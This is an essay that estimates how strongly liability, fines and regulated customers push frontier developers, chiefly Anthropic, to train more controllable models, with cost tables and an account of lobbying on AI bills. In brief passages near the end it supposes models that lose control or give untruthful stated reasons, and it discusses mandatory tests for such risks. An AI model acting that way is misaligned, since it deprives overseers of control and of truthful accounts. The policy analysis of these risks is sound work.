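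The best evidence of commercial demand comes from the start-up Goodfire, which had raised about $200 million by February 2026 from investors including Anthropic. Goodfire has worked with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic on models for biology and medicine. These partners hope to make scientific discoveries by studying what the models have learned, and they care less about legal compliance.

Goodfire's work for the Japanese company Rakuten is more closely tied to a legal duty. Goodfire built a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to find personal data in customers' messages. Rakuten has reason to want this, both to comply with privacy law and to protect its reputation. But the detector works as a filter and doesn't explain any decision.

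Frontier developers have found a similar use for interpretability. In January 2026, Google DeepMind described how it built detectors of this kind to spot attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. These detectors cost far less to run than a second language model that reads every message. So interpretability research can pay for itself by making filters cheaper, without making the main model easier to understand.

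Goodfire's investors are betting on future sales, so their money is weak evidence of customer demand. None of these projects shows a lender paying a frontier developer to explain its model because the law requires an explanation.

### What the $1.5 billion copyright settlement changed

The largest known legal bill for a frontier developer concerned its training data. A group of authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

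The settlement covered about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,100 per book. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. At that rate, Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion, many times its revenue. Even a small chance of such a verdict was a strong reason to settle.

Anthropic began buying and scanning printed books in 2024. This shows that the law can influence what goes into training, as the GDPR did when Meta paused its use of public posts. But training on purchased books instead of pirated copies doesn't make a model easier to control.

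Copyright could still affect the models themselves. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. On that view the illegal copy is inside the model, so filtering the output isn't enough. But an English court ruled the same month that an image generator's weights did not contain copies of the pictures used to train it.

American law isn't settled either. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that courts have not authoritatively resolved how copyright applies to training. If higher courts agreed with the Munich court, developers would have to train models that memorise less.

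### What developers earn and spend on research

Whether legal pressure is large depends on what else competes for a developer's money. Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because of its share prospectus. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

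Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it to serve customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). By the end of September, the total had reached $18.8 billion. If half of that went to research, Anthropic is spending about $12.5 billion a year on research computing, not including researchers' pay.

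OpenAI's spending is on a similar scale. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, uses audited accounts to put OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $38.5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company was on track to use $45 billion in cash in 2026.

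Each regulated customer is small by comparison. According to Sacra, Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers paid an average of about $2.2 million over the past year. A bank paying that much provides less than 0.005% of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers together provide about a quarter, so a request from one of them would matter far more.

### A rough estimate of the legal pressure

The yearly value to Anthropic of meeting legal duties through training can be written as

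V = (R × q × m + A + F) × k

R is Anthropic's yearly revenue, q is the share of it that Anthropic would lose if it couldn't help customers meet their legal duties, and m is the profit on each dollar of that revenue. A is the damages and F the fines that Anthropic could expect to avoid each year. k is the share of the total that training can secure but filters, contracts and documents can't.

| | Low | Middle | High |
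|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (R) | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Share that depends on legal duties (q) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Profit on that share, at 70 cents per dollar | $35 million | $350 million | $1,750 million |
| Damages avoided (A) | $20 million | $150 million | $500 million |
| Fines avoided (F) | $8 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| Total before cheaper substitutes | $63 million | $575 million | $2,550 million |
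| Share only training can secure (k) | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Legal pressure on training (V) | $3 million | $86 million | $765 million |

The value of m comes from Anthropic's accounts. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent less than $3 billion on computing to serve customers, or under 20 cents per dollar of revenue. The estimate subtracts about another 10 cents for sales and support.

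Nobody publishes a figure for q. The middle case assumes 1% because much of Anthropic's business is software development, where few of these duties apply. That is $500 million a year, or about as much as 230 of its large customers pay.

For damages, the low case assumes a few small settlements, the middle case assumes a loss the size of the copyright settlement once every ten years, and the high case assumes one that size every three years. The copyright settlement only indicates how large a claim can be, since a better-behaved model wouldn't have prevented it.

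The AI Act caps fines at 3% of the previous year's turnover. For Anthropic, the cap was about $138 million in 2026 and will be about $1.5 billion in 2027. The three cases assume a 0.5%, 5% and 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine each year. These chances are guesses, because the Commission hasn't yet fined anyone under these rules.

The highest value of k comes from the earlier choice between a filter and a training change, where training removed another 30% of the loss after the filter was in place. The other two values are lower because companies can meet many duties, such as logging, without any training.

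Changing one assumption at a time in the middle case shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption changed | Result with its low value | Result with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue that depends on legal duties | $39 million | $296 million |
| Share only training can secure | $29 million | $173 million |
| Damages avoided | $67 million | $139 million |
| Fines avoided | $76 million | $120 million |

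Nobody has measured the two numbers that most affect the estimate. A survey of how much AI spending depends on a legal duty would improve the estimate more than better forecasts of lawsuits and fines would.

### Small beside revenue, large beside a research team

The middle estimate of $86 million a year is 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue and 0.7% of its estimated yearly spending on research computing. Even the high estimate is only about 6% of that spending. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, seven times the middle yearly estimate.

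But $86 million could pay for a lot of safety research. Suppose a project to make a model's stated reasons more truthful needs 20 researchers at $1 million each, including benefits and overheads, plus $10 million for computing and outside experts. The middle figure would pay for almost three such projects a year, the high figure for about 25, and the low figure for three researchers.

Those comparisons assume that all the money goes to one purpose. If the legal pressure were spread evenly over the five properties in the first table, each would get about $17 million, a little over half the cost of one project. A developer also has no reason to spend $30 million on research that might fail unless it expects to gain more than that.

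The estimate covers one company that sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI faces more claims from consumers. If it settled the 33 suits grouped in San Francisco for an average of $10 million each, it would pay $330 million, or about 1% of what it spent in 2025. It could pay much more if juries awarded punitive damages or thousands more people sued.

The estimate also leaves out rare, severe outcomes. If Europe provides a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, a three-month suspension of sales there would cost $2.5 billion, more than the largest possible fine.

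Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Sacra, so its owners have far more to lose from a catastrophe than the table allows for. If the company had a 0.1% chance each year of facing a claim that bankrupted it, training that halved that chance would be worth about $480 million a year to the owners. Only part of that value would come from liability, because a developer that caused a catastrophe would probably lose its customers and its freedom to operate even if nobody sued.

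### Safety spending that no court ordered

Anthropic's safety rules can lead it to change its plans for reasons that have little to do with lawsuits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its amended prospectus that it may soon reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching it would trigger extra safety measures.

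Mowshowitz thought that in the original prospectus, Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem. Mowshowitz also thought that the company wanted investors to see it as a fairly normal business, and that it wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model anyway (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and gave security and alignment as the reasons. Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks at its third-quarter rate. If the delay eventually costs it even 2% of that, the loss will be about $156 million, almost twice the middle estimate of a year's legal pressure.

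Company law may encourage such decisions a little. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a person harmed by a model can't sue on that basis.

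### What developers ask of lawmakers

Developers' differing positions on liability are another sign of how much they expect it to cost. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic wanted the bill changed so that the state would penalise companies for actual or imminent catastrophes rather than for poor safety plans alone, and would consider the quality of a company's plan when judging whether it was at fault. After lawmakers made some of these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

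In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for some catastrophes, *Wired* reported. A developer would have qualified if it published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. A company would have little reason to support such a bill if it expected liability for catastrophes to cost it nothing. The bill would have weakened the incentive to prevent a disaster but rewarded developers for publishing safety reports.

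In comments to the White House in 2025, Google argued that the deployer should usually be responsible for a model's misuse, because the developer often can't see or control how another company uses the model. If lawmakers fully accepted this argument, companies that can't retrain the model would usually pay for its misuse.

Some in the industry have also spent money on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national AI law instead of many state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safety rules. A national law could limit or strengthen liability, but replacing state laws would remove some of the claims developers now face.

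Anthropic's recent proposals are mostly about testing before release. In June, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. He called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* that the company gave American lawmakers its own draft bill on AI safety and security in October. Rozen (2026) reports in *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* that the company also told California's governor that officials should be able to ask a court to block the release of a risky model. Sellers reports that Amodei asked for mandatory checks again in November.

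A mandatory test for loss of control would create legal demand for controllability. If a model failed, the developer would have to fix or contain it before selling it, and a written policy wouldn't be enough. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own position. They would have a point, since a company with more than $140 billion available can afford tests that a small rival can't, but that doesn't make the tests less useful.

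Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration now favours using liability to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects disputes over who should pay. If lawmakers put more of the cost on developers, the damages developers face could rise, and so could the share of those damages that only training can prevent. If lawmakers put more of it on deployers, such as banks and hospitals, those deployers would have more reason to demand better models, but they would still have to persuade a developer that earns very little from each of them.
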